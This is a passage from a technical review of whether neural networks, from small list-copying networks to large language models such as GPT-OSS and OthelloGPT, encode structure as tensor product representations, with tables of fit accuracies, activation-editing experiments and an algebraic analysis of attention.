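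On the sorting task, bag-of-words accuracy fell to between 0.25 and 0.28 with a tree-shaped decoder, while tree positions scored between 0.82 and 0.98. These networks encoded more than which digits were present, even though the sorted answer doesn't depend on input order. Input order that doesn't affect the answer disappears from the encoding only if the decoder doesn't use structure in some other way.

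### Encoders of real sentences

In the same paper, McCoy and colleagues fitted TPRs to four published networks that turn English sentences into vectors. These networks had no decoder that could reproduce the sentence, so the researchers trained classifiers on the original vectors, then gave the classifiers the fitted vectors and counted how often their answers stayed the same.

On three tests (the sentiment of film reviews, whether two sentences are paraphrases, and how similar two sentences are), a bag of words did about as well as any other scheme. The fourth test was *natural language inference*, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Here structure made a difference for three of the networks:

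| Network | How it reads a sentence | Best scheme with structure | Bag-of-words |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | in both directions | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| SPINN | along a grammatical tree | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| SST | along a grammatical tree | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Skip-thought | left to right | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Tree positions were the best scheme for both tree-shaped networks. One of these, SPINN, was trained on the same inference problems as InferSent, but for InferSent tree positions were no better than counting from the left. This difference resembles the effect of architecture on digit lists. For Skip-thought, no scheme did clearly better than guessing among three answers, which would score about 0.33.

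A second test used sentences chosen to isolate the roles. If a network encodes positions counted from the left, subtracting its vector for *I see* from its vector for *I see now* should leave only the contribution of *now* in third position. Subtracting *you know* from *you know now* should leave the same thing. This fails if positions are counted from the right, because removing *now* changes the position of every other word. McCoy and colleagues wrote sets of such equations for each role scheme, and all four networks did worst on the bag-of-words set. The networks therefore encode some structure, but word identity largely masks it in ordinary sentences.

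The sorting experiment suggests that these networks may encode little word order because their training tasks can mostly be solved without it. McCoy and colleagues note that a model that ignored word order had already done well at natural language inference. But the comparison is not controlled, because the four networks differ in architecture, size and training data as well as in task.

### Four architectures on letter lists

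All the list networks of 2018 were recurrent. In 2026 McCoy and colleagues asked whether TPR structure was peculiar to such networks, and trained four architectures to copy, reverse and interleave lists of one to six letters:

- A *multi-layer perceptron* takes in all six positions at once, with padding for shorter lists, and passes them through a fixed series of layers. It has neither recurrence nor attention.
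- A *gated recurrent unit* (GRU) network is a recurrent network with learned gates, which control how much of its vector each new letter overwrites.
- A standard transformer has an encoder that produces one vector per letter and a decoder that can consult all of them.
- A *bottleneck transformer* is identical except that its decoder can consult only the vector at the first position.

McCoy and colleagues invented the bottleneck transformer for this study because the standard transformer makes the task too easy. The standard one has a separate vector for every letter, so each vector needs to hold only one letter and its position, and the decoder can look up whichever vector it needs. The TPR formula then has just one filler-role pair per vector, so there is nothing to add up. A good fit shows that a letter's vector depends on the letter and its position but hardly at all on its neighbours.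 It doesn't show how a transformer combines several letters in one vector. The bottleneck forces the transformer to combine them, and because attention in the encoder runs in both directions, the vector at the first position can collect information from the whole list.

There were ten networks for each of the 12 combinations of architecture and task, and five role schemes were fitted to each network, for a total of 600 fits. All the networks learned their tasks almost perfectly. Bidirectional roles had an average accuracy above 0.99 in 11 of the 12 combinations and 0.973 in the other, the bottleneck transformer trained on reversal.

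The one-directional schemes mostly followed the 2018 pattern. Counting from the left usually worked better for copying, counting from the right for reversing, and neither for most of the interleaving networks. Some architectures didn't fit this pattern, and the 2026 paper cites McCoy's 2022 dissertation for a discussion of why. So architecture influences which positions a network treats as equivalent, even when every architecture's encoding fits the same general formula.

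### Sorting again

McCoy and colleagues also trained the four architectures to sort letters alphabetically. The multi-layer perceptron needed a vector of 128 numbers instead of 64 to do this well. A bag of words fitted all four architectures at least reasonably well on this task, though it had failed for all of them on the others. The effect found in 2018 is therefore not specific to recurrent networks.

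The fits were looser than before. McCoy and colleagues added a scheme in which a letter's role is its alphabetical rank within the list, so that Q M Z C has the ranks third, second, fourth and first. The best scheme for each architecture was:

| Architecture | Best scheme for sorting | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron | alphabetical rank | 0.979 |
| GRU | Wickelroles | 0.935 |
| Standard transformer | alphabetical rank | 0.871 |
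| Bottleneck transformer | Wickelroles | 0.979 |

One would expect to find alphabetical rank if an encoder had already done some of the sorting. The success of Wickelroles is more surprising, because a letter's neighbours in the input are irrelevant to the answer. Bidirectional roles also did better than a bag of words for most of the architectures.

Some information about the original order thus survives in networks that don't need it, which the demands of the task can't explain. An encoder that receives letters in order may carry traces of that order into its vector, and training puts little pressure on the network to remove them as long as the decoder still produces the right output. This is some of the better evidence in these experiments for a bottom-up influence, although it concerns leftover information and not the main structure of the encoding. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the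 sorting networks may have only a rough version of TPR structure, or may mix several kinds of role.

### Which networks reuse their parts?

These accuracies measure only additivity. To look for systematic binding, McCoy and colleagues applied the withheld-pair test to the networks that copied, reversed and interleaved letters. The next table gives the accuracies on the lists they used to tune the fit. Each list contained two withheld pairs, so the baseline is 0.50.

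| Architecture | Copy | Reverse | Interleave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GRU | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Bottleneck transformer | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Standard transformer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Some of these scores depend heavily on the penalty for unneeded coordinates. Without it, the interleaving bottleneck transformer scored 0.54, barely above the baseline, and the interleaving GRU scored 0.70. The perceptron and the standard transformer needed no penalty.

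The final test used other letters and positions. On lists with several withheld pairs, 11 of the 12 combinations averaged well above the baseline, though the ten runs varied widely for some combinations. The exception was the standard transformer trained to interleave, even though it had scored 1.00 during tuning and has a bidirectional fit above 0.99 when no pairs are missing. Tuning used only two of the six withheld letters. The network may have a regular code for some pairs but not others, or the fit may have failed for another reason.

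### Networks that store position as size

A study of GRUs appears to contradict these results. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to repeat lists of up to nine symbols, drawn from a set of 30. They varied the size of the network's vector from 48 to 1,024 numbers. Even the smallest networks repeated 95% of the lists perfectly.

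They first looked for a separate *linear subspace* for each position, meaning a set of directions in the vector that holds the symbol at that position and nothing else. If such subspaces exist, copying the contents of one from another list's vector changes just one symbol in the output. They then tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols. The table shows how often each type of edit produced exactly the intended list. The last row shows a third type, which they devised after the first two failed on small networks.

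| Edit | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Subspace for each neighbouring pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scaled symbol vectors | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The third edit came from examining the gates of a small GRU, which close gradually as the list goes on, so each symbol is added to the vector with a smaller magnitude than the one before. A symbol has the same direction wherever it occurs, and its magnitude encodes its position. Csordás and colleagues call this an *onion representation* because the decoder has to peel off one layer at a time.

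The two-letter example from the start of this report shows how it works. Let A be (1, 2) and B be (3, 1), and let the second letter enter at a tenth of its strength. AB becomes (1, 2) + (0.3, 0.1) = (1.3, 2.1), and BA becomes (3.1, 1.2). To read (1.3, 2.1), the decoder finds the closest letter, A, and outputs it. It then subtracts A, leaving (0.3, 0.1), which is a tenth of B. No single matrix could extract the second letter directly, because the first letter's much larger contribution lies in the same directions.

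Csordás and colleagues presented this as a counterexample to a strong form of the *linear representation hypothesis*, according to which networks encode every concept as a direction in their vectors, and it is a good one. But it still has TPR structure, at least as their own equations describe it. They write the memory as a sum of symbol vectors (the fillers), each multiplied by a scale that depends on its position (the role). In the two-letter example the roles are the single numbers 1 and 0.1, and the encodings of AB and BA have the same sum as those of AA and BB, as any additive encoding requires. The onion's roles are not linearly independent, so it lacks exact unbinding. Its parts combine linearly, but the decoder must read them non-linearly.

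In a related 2026 reply, Zhang and McCoy argue that TPRs can capture structures of this type, and cite their own recurrent networks, in which a TPR fit succeeded where linear probes partly failed. But those networks had vectors of 256 numbers, so this result does not cover the sizes at which only the onion edit worked. The letter-list GRUs of McCoy and colleagues come closer, with vectors of 64 numbers. A bidirectional TPR fitted them almost perfectly, but their lists had at most six letters. For the smallest networks of Csordás and colleagues, the evidence for an additive code is that the onion edit worked, though it failed in 13% to 17% of cases.

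The study also identifies two architectural factors, size and feedback. Keeping 30 symbols in nine positions apart by direction alone requires 270 distinguishable directions, which is a lot for a vector of 64 numbers, whereas the onion needs only 30. The decoder in these experiments also received each symbol it had just produced as its next input, which allowed it to remove a layer. When Csordás and colleagues trained small networks without this feedback, the networks stored positions in linear subspaces, so changing how the network read the vector had again changed how it wrote it.

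### Reading the results as one design

The list experiments form a grid of tasks and architectures. In both studies, the task consistently determined whether order mattered in the encoding, except when tree-shaped decoders sorted lists, and it strongly influenced which roles fitted.

The effect of architecture is less consistent. In the 2026 grid, every combination of architecture and order-dependent task had a close additive fit. The 2018 grid contains 27 such combinations, and at least one scheme reached an accuracy of 0.80 in only 12 of them. Those 12 were all nine combinations with a one-way decoder and three of the nine with a tree-shaped decoder. No scheme reached 0.80 in any of the nine with a two-way decoder.

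The 2026 architectures differ greatly in how they process a list, but none has a tree-shaped or two-way decoder. Their uniform results therefore support only the conclusion that recurrence, attention and plain layers all lead to additive encodings when the decoder writes the list from left to right or produces all the positions at once. A low score in the 2018 grid is also ambiguous, because the network may use roles outside the six schemes.

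Some possible causes were the same in every cell, so the grid can't show their effects. Every network started from random parameters and learned by gradient descent. If gradient descent itself favours additive codes, it would have done so in every cell. In 2026 every network also trained with *dropout*, which sets a random tenth of certain values to zero at each step. The data hardly varied either, since the inputs were always short lists of arbitrary symbols, with no grammar and no tendency for particular symbols to occur together.

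The tasks are also more alike than their names suggest. For a list of known length, copying, reversing and interleaving are fixed rearrangements of the same items, so a vector with enough information for one has enough for all three. Each requires every letter and its exact position, and the network must output the letters separately. Sorting requires every letter but not its position. No task in the grid required order for a different purpose, such as deciding whether a list is a palindrome, or required only part of the list, such as its third letter. A network trained on such a task might not need an encoding from which every letter can be recovered, and these experiments don't show whether it would still develop a sum of filler-role pairs.

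## Which large transformers have this structure, and what does their agreement show?

TPRs also fit large language models, which learn from ordinary text instead of a made-up list task. McCoy and colleagues found close fits in all seven they examined: GPT-2-XL, Pythia-12b, Llama-3.1-8b, OLMo-2-13B, Qwen3-14b, GPT-OSS-20b and Gemma-3-27b. The number in most of the names is the approximate parameter count in billions. All seven models have publicly available parameters, which outsiders need in order to inspect the vectors. From the newest release in each of several prominent families, the researchers chose the largest model that would run on a single graphics processor.

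### Reading a sentence back from its full stop

In these models, each token's vector can draw only on that token and earlier ones, so the full stop's vector is the first that can combine information from the whole sentence. Earlier studies had recovered sentiment and much of the preceding text from the vectors of punctuation marks. McCoy and colleagues therefore fitted TPRs to the full stop's vector at five depths, from the first layer to the last.

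A language model has no component that turns a full-stop vector back into a sentence, so the researchers trained a small transformer as a decoder. It received one full-stop vector and had to write out the preceding words. An answer counted as correct only if every word was right.

| Text before the full stop | Decoder's accuracy on the real vectors | Best-fitting roles | Accuracy on the fitted vectors |
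|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of three to five nouns | mostly above 85% | bidirectional | about the same |
| Simple sentences (*The spy helped the poet*) | 100% | subject, verb, object | 100% |
| Complex sentences, with relative clauses, passives and so on | mostly above 50% | bidirectional | often much higher |

The simple sentences can't show whether the roles are based on grammar or only on word position, because the subject is always the second word. In the complex sentences, a word's position doesn't determine its grammatical role. McCoy and colleagues defined a word's syntactic role as the chain of grammatical relations that links it to the main verb, such as "adjective of the subject of the main verb". These roles fitted consistently worse than bidirectional ones, which was unexpected because many earlier studies had found grammatical information in language models.

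The decoder had learned to write words in order, so it may have favoured roles based on word position. To check, the researchers trained new decoders to write out the sentence's grammatical tree, in two notations, and gave them the same fitted vectors. Bidirectional roles still did best. The full stop's vector seems to encode mainly word order, from which a decoder can derive the grammar. The vectors of other tokens may still encode grammatical structure.

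Constituent surgery worked here too. When McCoy and colleagues replaced one word's contribution in the vector for a five-word list or a two-clause sentence, the decoder produced the intended new text almost as often as it decoded unedited vectors correctly. The fits also passed the withheld-pair test in all seven models, except at the first layer of some, where accuracy was no better than the baseline. At that layer the full stop has received information through only one round of attention, so a systematic code may take several layers to build.

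However, the decoder was new, so its success shows that the information is present in the form of a TPR, but not that the language model itself uses that form.

### Six tasks inside GPT-OSS

To test whether a language model uses this structure, McCoy and colleagues had the model act as its own decoder. They gave GPT-OSS a problem, replaced its vectors for every token that varied between problems with fitted ones at all 25 layers, and let it write its answer. This took over 3,000 hours of processor time, so they ran the test on only one model.

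The table shows the six tasks, with simplified examples. The third column gives the number of roles in the best-fitting scheme. The last column gives accuracy on problems with two withheld pairs, where the baseline is 0.50. These are the scores used to tune the fit.

| Task | Example | Roles | Accuracy, two withheld pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7 + −6 × 3 gives −11 | 185 | 0.43 |
| Syllogisms | *No agents are painters* and *All gamblers are painters* give *No gamblers are agents* | 1,772 | 0.94 |
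| Running Python code | a function that puts Q in front turns S, M, V into Q, S, M, V | 3,771 | 1.00 |
| Active to passive | *The spy helped the poet* becomes *The poet was helped by the spy* | 1,130 | 1.00 |
| Past to present | *The spy helped the poet* becomes *The spy helps the poet* | 1,130 | 1.00 |
| Statement to question | *The spy would help the poet* becomes *Would the spy help the poet?* | 1,283 | 1.00 |

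The role schemes differed in whether a token's vector held only that token or all the earlier tokens as well. They also differed in whether they counted positions the same way for every task or used positions specific to the task, such as "second letter of the list called x" or "adjective of the object".

The scheme that fitted best used task-specific positions and included the earlier tokens. In *The spy helped the poet*, it gives the vector at *helped* three fillers: *the*, *spy* and *helped*. The role of *spy* is "subject noun, as recorded at the verb" in that vector and "subject noun, as recorded at the object noun" in the vector at *poet*. The same word can therefore be encoded differently in each later vector, which makes sense if the model uses different information about the subject at the verb and at the object.

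With the task-specific scheme, GPT-OSS did almost as well using the fitted vectors as using its own. The largest gap was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. With its own vectors, GPT-OSS's accuracy was 76% on syllogisms, 94% on passives and above 96% on the other tasks. Bidirectional roles that included the earlier tokens did nearly as well as the task-specific scheme on the three language tasks. The task-specific scheme usually had the most roles, but on syllogisms it performed best with 1,772 roles, while another scheme had 1,956.

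These fits were also too small to be lookup tables. Each role had a vector of only 50 numbers, so hundreds or thousands of roles could not all be independent of one another. The withheld-pair results also suggest that the fits were not lookup tables for any task except arithmetic, which failed the final test as well. McCoy and colleagues do not explain the exception. GPT-OSS may encode numbers in a way that depends irregularly on their position. The arithmetic test was also unusually hard because it withheld three of the ten digits from each position, which left little data for predicting them.

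### Moving one adjective

Edits give more direct evidence that GPT-OSS uses the structure. Take the sentence *The economists stopped the polite tourists*, which the model has to put into the present tense. Suppose an experimenter wants it to answer as if the economists had been the polite ones. The prompt stays the same, and only the vectors change:

1. Use the fitted TPR of each layer to compute the contribution of *polite* as an adjective of the object, and subtract it from the vectors that should contain it.
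2. Compute the contribution of *polite* as an adjective of the subject, and add that instead.
3. Make these changes in every vector that the analysis predicts would differ. In the intended sentence, *polite* comes before *economists* and *stopped*, so the vectors at those words need a trace of it that they didn't have.
4. Let GPT-OSS write its answer. The edit succeeds if the answer is *The polite economists stop the tourists*.

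Edits that moved an adjective succeeded 98.0% of the time, and those that moved a prepositional phrase succeeded 89.2% of the time. Moving a whole relative clause involves many bindings and can require a verb to switch between singular and plural. These edits succeeded 95.8% of the time. Other edits changed a filler. For example, replacing 3 with 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type succeeded 97.8% of the time. The average over all 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%.

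McCoy and colleagues also tried editing only the vector of the word in question. This worked nearly as well for replacing a filler but much worse for changing a role. A word's identity is therefore stored mostly in its own vector, while its place in the structure is spread over the vectors of many tokens.

Two pairs of sentences test whether such an edit simply moves a word from one position to another. *The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian* can become *The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian*. *The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian* can become *The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian*. In both cases *popular* moves from fifth place to eighth, but the grammatical change is different. If only word order mattered, the edit computed for one sentence should also work on the other. For these sentences, in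 the tense task, each edit succeeded every time on its own sentence and never on the other. The contrast was weaker for some sentences with relative clauses, where mismatched edits worked up to 61% of the time, but matched edits always did better.

GPT-OSS must have learned the positional information that these edits change. The original transformer adds a vector for each position to its input, so an edit there might succeed by swapping one of these built-in vectors for another. GPT-OSS adds no such vectors and uses position only to calculate attention weights, so any record of position in its residual stream must have developed during training.

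### What follows if the vectors are TPRs

Zhang and McCoy show that if the vectors of language models have TPR structure, four other methods for studying them would be expected to succeed. They fitted TPRs to sentences such as *the actor will see the chef*, in which only the subject, verb and object vary. The fits accounted for more than 90% of the variance in three embedding models, which turn a text into one vector, and more than 60% in the full-stop vectors of three language models. Zhang and McCoy suggest that the fit is lower for the language models because they are not trained to represent a sentence in the full-stop vector.

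One of the four methods uses additive analogies. If two sentences differ only in their subject, all their other bindings cancel when one vector is subtracted from the other:

v(*actor sees chef*) − v(*linguist sees chef*) = W((f_actor − f_linguist) ⊗ r_subject)

The right-hand side doesn't mention the verb or the object, so the difference should be the same whatever they are. In the embedding model ModernBERT, the differences between such pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with each other and 0.94 with the difference that the TPR predicts. (A cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.)

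A linear probe can be derived from unbinding. To find the subject, one can undo W and b, multiply by the unbinding vector for the subject role, and compare the result with the filler vectors. These steps are all linear, so they combine into one matrix and offset, which is the form of a linear probe. Zhang and McCoy built probes this way, without training them as probes, and found that these probes largely matched trained ones. On digit sequences, both kinds did badly at the same positions.

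A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of features, only a few of which are active for any input, and uses them to rebuild the original vector. With a TPR, one can calculate the features instead of learning them, using a separate feature for each filler-role pair, such as *actor* as subject. Autoencoders built this way accounted for 96% of the variance on average. In five of the six models, over 99% of comparisons showed a feature to be more active for a sentence containing its pair than for one without it.

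The last method, activation patching, copies a vector from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. Suppose one prompt begins *the linguist will see the student* and another *the actor will see the student*, and both continue *the student will be seen by the*. Copying the right vector from the first run into the second should make the model continue with *linguist*. Zhang and McCoy calculated the difference between the two vectors from a fitted TPR instead of running the model on both prompts. Across all layers and tokens in three language models, the effects of patching with these calculated differences correlated at more than 0.999 with those of ordinary patching.

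Analogies, patching and a set of features with one per role-filler pair need only additivity, so they would work just as well with a lookup table. The probes reuse the same filler vectors for every role, but their fits have too many coordinates to rule out a lookup table. The patching fits, for example, used 128 numbers per filler for only 82 words, and four numbers per role for three roles. An exploratory experiment by Zhang and McCoy gives better evidence for systematic binding. They left some pairs out of the fitting data and found that the approximation also worked for those pairs.

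### Squares and colours in Othello

In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) studied OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on 20 million games of Othello and no language. In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. The model receives only a list of moves and predicts which moves are legal next. Earlier work found that linear probes can read the state of the whole board from the model's vectors if each square is labelled as empty, the current player's or the opponent's.

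With three labels for each of 64 squares, the probes need 192 separate directions. Each direction has 512 numbers, which makes 98,304 in all. Lee and colleagues replaced them with a probe that treats squares as roles and colours (including "empty") as fillers. It has a vector of 52 numbers for each square, a vector of two numbers for each colour, and a linear map from the network's vector to a grid of 52 by 2:

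64 × 52 + 3 × 2 + 52 × 2 × 512 = 56,582

This probe was as accurate as the separate ones, at 99%, with about 58% as many numbers. Ordinary compression of the 192 directions to the same overall size lowered accuracy to 85%. Using the probe to change a square's colour in the network's vectors changed the network's predicted moves to those that would be legal on the altered board, with almost no errors.

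The saving in numbers is weak evidence that OthelloGPT's own code is built from squares and colours. As a control in the same study, Lee and colleagues gave each square-colour pair an independent random vector and added these up for each board. This code has no systematic binding, yet a TPR probe also reached 99% on it. Such a probe only has to read out the board, whereas the fits of McCoy and colleagues had to reproduce the network's vectors.

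The arrangement of the square vectors is more informative. About 60% of the vectors nearest to a square's vector belonged to its neighbours on the board. The distance between squares, in rows and columns, explained 54% of the variance in how similar their vectors were, compared with 24% for the random code. OthelloGPT's vectors therefore contain regularities across squares that a random table of pairs lacks. Lee and colleagues still claim only that the network's linear directions can be factored as a TPR, not that the network itself represents the board as one.

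### How exact is the structure?

There are three main views on how neural networks relate to symbols. *Eliminativism* holds that symbols are at best a rough description of what a network does, so the success of networks allows theories of the mind to do without symbols. *Implementationalism*, the view of Fodor and Pylyshyn, holds that a network can succeed at symbolic tasks only by implementing a true symbol system. *Limitivism*, an intermediate view that Smolensky proposed in 1988, holds that networks approach symbol systems in some limit, but actual networks realize them only approximately. McCoy and colleagues favour limitivism, without choosing between limits such as endless training, unlimited size, perfect numerical precision or zero noise.

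Part of McCoy and colleagues' evidence is that edits to GPT-OSS usually work but fail about one time in ten, whereas a true symbol system would respond correctly every time. Their other evidence comes from the vectors at the full stops of complex sentences. At GPT-OSS's middle layer, the decoder, which had trained only on real vectors, reproduced 71% of sentences from real vectors but 96% from the fitted ones. They infer that the real vectors have a TPR structure with deviations. The decoder learned to rely on the structure, so it does better when the deviations are gone.

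Neither result is decisive. An edit can fail because the fitted contribution is slightly wrong, even if the model's own code is exact. The comparison also favors the fitted vectors, because the formula receives the sentence itself and adds every word at full strength, including words that the real vector may encode only weakly. The 96% shows that the decoder can read the typical code very well, but not that the model stores nearly every sentence in full.

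The deviations are also not random, because only three words vary in Zhang and McCoy's sentences and the full-stop vector depends on nothing else. A TPR with enough coordinates can fit any additive encoding, so unless the fitting fell short, the variance it missed (up to 40% in the language models) must come from particular combinations of words. An implementationalist could dismiss this remainder as a by-product, while an eliminativist could say that it produces the interesting behaviour.

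McCoy and colleagues leave open whether the deviations are useful, perhaps for handling the fuzzy, statistical aspects of language. Their experiments were unlikely to show such a benefit, because a simple program could solve all the tasks exactly.

Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, reaches a similar middle position from evidence about individual parts of networks. In one translation network, changing a single unit switched a whole Spanish phrase from feminine to masculine, from *las partes interesadas* to *los partidos interesados*. Some attention components link a possessive such as *its* almost exclusively to its noun, while others spread their attention widely. Boleda argues that the architecture permits both sharp and graded behaviour, because functions such as the sigmoid change smoothly for inputs near zero but act almost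 like a switch for large ones. Pressure from language data determines which behaviour develops where.

### What agreement among transformers can prove

Boleda's evidence that data pushes neural networks toward symbol-like representations includes units that respond to grammatical properties and recur in separately trained copies of the same language model. This recurrence shows that the units don't depend on a particular random initialization. But the copies share the same data, architecture and training objective, so their agreement doesn't show which of these produced the units.

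The seven language models are all transformers trained by gradient descent to predict the next token, and their training texts, drawn largely from the web, overlap heavily. If any one of these shared features were enough to produce TPR structure, all seven models would have it. They therefore aren't seven independent tests of any explanation.

The models' agreement does rule out explanations that rely on features only some of them have. They range from about 1.5 billion to 27 billion parameters, and their vectors from 1,600 to 5,376 numbers. GPT-2-XL dates from 2019, before developers routinely trained language models further to follow instructions, so the structure doesn't require that training. GPT-2-XL adds a learned vector for each position to its input, but GPT-OSS doesn't, so the structure doesn't require those vectors either. For the full-stop vectors, these conclusions cover only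 lists and short sentences from templates.

Two of the other networks, ModernBERT and OthelloGPT, each differ in one more respect. ModernBERT processes text in both directions and was trained to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. OthelloGPT was trained on moves in a game. But the rules of Othello are themselves a symbolic system, and the evidence that OthelloGPT's internal representations are TPRs is weaker. Both networks are also still transformers. The small networks that manipulate lists show that attention isn't necessary for TPR structure on those tasks, but they don't show whether a network without attention would develop it from ordinary text.

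State-space language models such as Mamba work without attention. They read a text in order and compress everything so far into a fixed-size state, so they have to pack many words into the same numbers. A limited literature search found no TPR analysis of a state-space model, a linear recurrent network or any other large language model that isn't a transformer. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) notes that research on the inner workings of language models still focuses mostly on transformers, even though tools for examining Mamba exist.

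The closest available comparison is with the recurrent and tree-shaped sentence encoders from 2018. TPRs fit them much less closely, but those networks were also far smaller and were trained on different tasks. If a state-space model trained on the same text as a transformer had equally clear TPR structure, attention could not be the reason language models develop it. The text, the next-token objective and gradient descent would all remain possible causes.

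## How could the architecture produce such representations?

A transformer moves information between positions by adding vectors, so its architecture might produce something like a TPR whatever the task. Algebra shows that, under one condition, the output of an attention layer is exactly a linearly transformed TPR.

### What one attention layer computes

An attention layer contains several *heads* that work in parallel. Each head computes a vector called a *query* for the position that is receiving information. It also computes a vector called a *key* for every position it can read, and takes the dot product of the query with each key. An operation called *softmax* turns these dot products into positive weights that sum to 1. The head then multiplies the vector at each position by a matrix, scales the result by that position's weight, and adds the scaled vectors together.

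Let x_j be the vector at position j, α_hj the weight that head h gives to position j, and M_h the matrix of head h. With H heads, the layer's output is

Σ_h Σ_j α_hj M_h x_j

Now collect the weights that position j receives from all the heads into one list, a_j = (α_1j, …, α_Hj). The tensor product x_j ⊗ a_j is a grid, and its column h is x_j multiplied by α_hj. Stack the columns of a grid into one long vector (written vec), and place the heads' matrices side by side as W = [M_1 … M_H]. Multiplying the long vector by W applies M_1 to the first column, M_2 to the second and so on, and adds the results. The layer's output is therefore

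W vec(Σ_j x_j ⊗ a_j)

This is a linearly transformed TPR with an offset of zero. The fillers are the token vectors, and the role of position j is a_j, the list of weights that the heads give it. These weights must depend only on position, because if they also depend on which tokens are present, a_j is not a fixed role vector.

The letters from the earlier example, A = (1, 2) and B = (3, 1), illustrate the identity. If one head reads only the first position and another reads both positions equally, the role vectors are (1, 0.5) for the first position and (0, 0.5) for the second.

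| | AB | BA |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 collects | (1, 2) | (3, 1) |
| Head 2 collects | (2, 1.5) | (2, 1.5) |
| Twice head 2, minus head 1 | (3, 1), which is B | (1, 2), which is A |

Head 1 gives the first letter directly. The last line recovers the second letter by unbinding, even though no head read only that position.

The identity also accounts for details of the fits to trained transformers. Softmax makes the weights sum to 1, so adding a letter to a list lowers the weights of the others. Even if the dot products depend only on the distance from the left, the second letter will therefore have a different role in a list of four than in a list of five, which is also true of bidirectional roles.

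The attention weights also depend on the position receiving the information, so each role belongs to a pair of positions. The best-fitting roles for GPT-OSS, such as "subject noun, as recorded at the verb", have this form. McCoy and colleagues chose this form partly because attention compares a query from one token with a key from another.

### Where distinct roles come from

If every head attends uniformly to a list of n letters, every weight is 1/n and all positions have the same role vector. The output is then a bag of words, which is additive but doesn't record order. The architecture makes the output a sum, but something else has to make the role vectors differ between positions.

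The position vectors that many transformers add to their input may look like the missing ingredient, but they are not enough. Suppose that the vector at each position is a token vector t plus a position vector p. Summing these vectors over AB gives

(t_A + p₁) + (t_B + p₂) = (t_B + p₁) + (t_A + p₂)

and the right-hand side is the sum for BA. While the vectors are separate, each letter shares a vector with its own position, which keeps the two together. Once a uniform sum merges the vectors, the total shows which letters and which positions were present but not how they were paired.

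Position vectors can still help indirectly. A head computes queries and keys from the vectors at each position, so it can learn to give more weight to the first position than to the second. The role vectors a₁ and a₂ then differ, and the layer binds letters to positions.

GPT-OSS has no built-in position vectors, which rules out the simplest architectural explanation, that the roles are just the vectors the designers added. But position still affects its attention weights, and those weights are the roles in the identity, so the architecture could still produce the roles through attention.

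Language models also get information about token order because each token can read only itself and earlier tokens. In a simplified network that consists only of two layers of uniform attention, each layer just averages what it reads. After the first layer, position k holds the average of the first k tokens. The second layer averages those averages, so the third position combines the first three tokens with weights of 11/18, 5/18 and 2/18. The first token has the largest weight because it contributed to every average. The sequence AB therefore gives three quarters of A plus one quarter of B at the last position, and BA gives the reverse.

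An untrained stack of layers can therefore encode order, but only weakly. Like the small recurrent networks of Csordás and colleagues, it encodes order in the size of each token's contribution, so neither allows exact unbinding. Exact unbinding requires several heads or routes with different weights.

### Where the identity breaks

In real transformers, attention usually depends on content. Suppose a head gives the letter A twice the weight of B wherever it appears, and the letters have the vectors A = (1, 2) and B = (3, 1). The head's output is (2A + B)/3 = (5/3, 5/3) for both AB and BA, A for AA, and B for BB. The outputs for AB and BA therefore sum to (10/3, 10/3), while those for AA and BB sum to (4, 3). The two sums would be equal if the encoding were additive.

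Softmax causes the failure by making the weight of each letter depend on the letters around it. Without softmax, the weight could depend only on the letter and its position. The encoding would then be additive, but each letter-position pair could have its own unrelated weight, so systematic binding could still fail.

Transformers also contain *feed-forward layers*, which apply a non-linear function to the vector at each position separately. Their effect depends on whether they come before or after the positions are added together. Suppose A is 1, B is 3, the second position subtracts 2, and a unit replaces negative numbers with zero before the addition. The unit outputs 1 for A and 3 for B in first position, and 0 for A and 1 for B in second position. The sum is then 2 for AB and 3 for BA, so a uniform sum preserves order. The encoding is additive, but its four contributions are not products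 of a letter number and a position number. If they were, multiplying the contributions for AB (1 × 1) would give the same result as multiplying those for BA (3 × 0).

A feed-forward layer before the sum can create distinct contributions for different positions without making them systematic. A feed-forward layer after the sum acts on all the letters at once and can also destroy additivity.

*Normalisation*, which rescales each vector by a measure of its spread, also departs from the identity. The scale depends on everything in the vector, so changing one letter alters the contribution of every other letter slightly. This does little harm if the spread is similar for all inputs.

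The identity still holds for two attention layers in a row if the attention weights depend only on position, because the output is still linear in the tokens. Each route through the two layers, such as head 3 followed by head 5, has its own matrix, and the role of a position lists how much of its token arrives by each route. Each layer also adds its output to its input, which adds one more route per layer. With eight heads per layer, two layers have 9 × 9 = 81 routes, so a deeper network can have much richer roles. However, later layers calculate their attention weights from vectors that already mix several tokens, which makes it harder for the weights to be independent of content.

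A trained transformer need not satisfy any of these conditions, so the architecture doesn't guarantee the close fits that McCoy and colleagues found. The identity shows that the architecture can easily produce a TPR, but a close fit still requires training to keep the departures from these conditions small or make them cancel out.

### Attention as a memory for bindings

The identity treats attention weights as roles. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, derive a different connection, in which the keys are the roles. They start with an attention head that has no softmax, so that the weight of position j is the plain dot product of its key k_j with the query q. Writing v_j for the *value*, which is the vector that the head retrieves from position j, they rearrange the head's output:

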